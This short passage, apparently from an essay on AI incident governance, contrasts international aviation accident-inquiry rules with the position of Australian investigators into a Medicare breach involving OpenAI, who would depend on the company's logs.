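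Under an international aviation convention, the country where an accident happens leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. On that model, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, and American officials would have taken part with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. The Australians would still have needed OpenAI's logs, whereas Ethiopia could take the flight recorders from the wreckage of a Boeing airliner and choose a French laboratory to read them rather than an American one.
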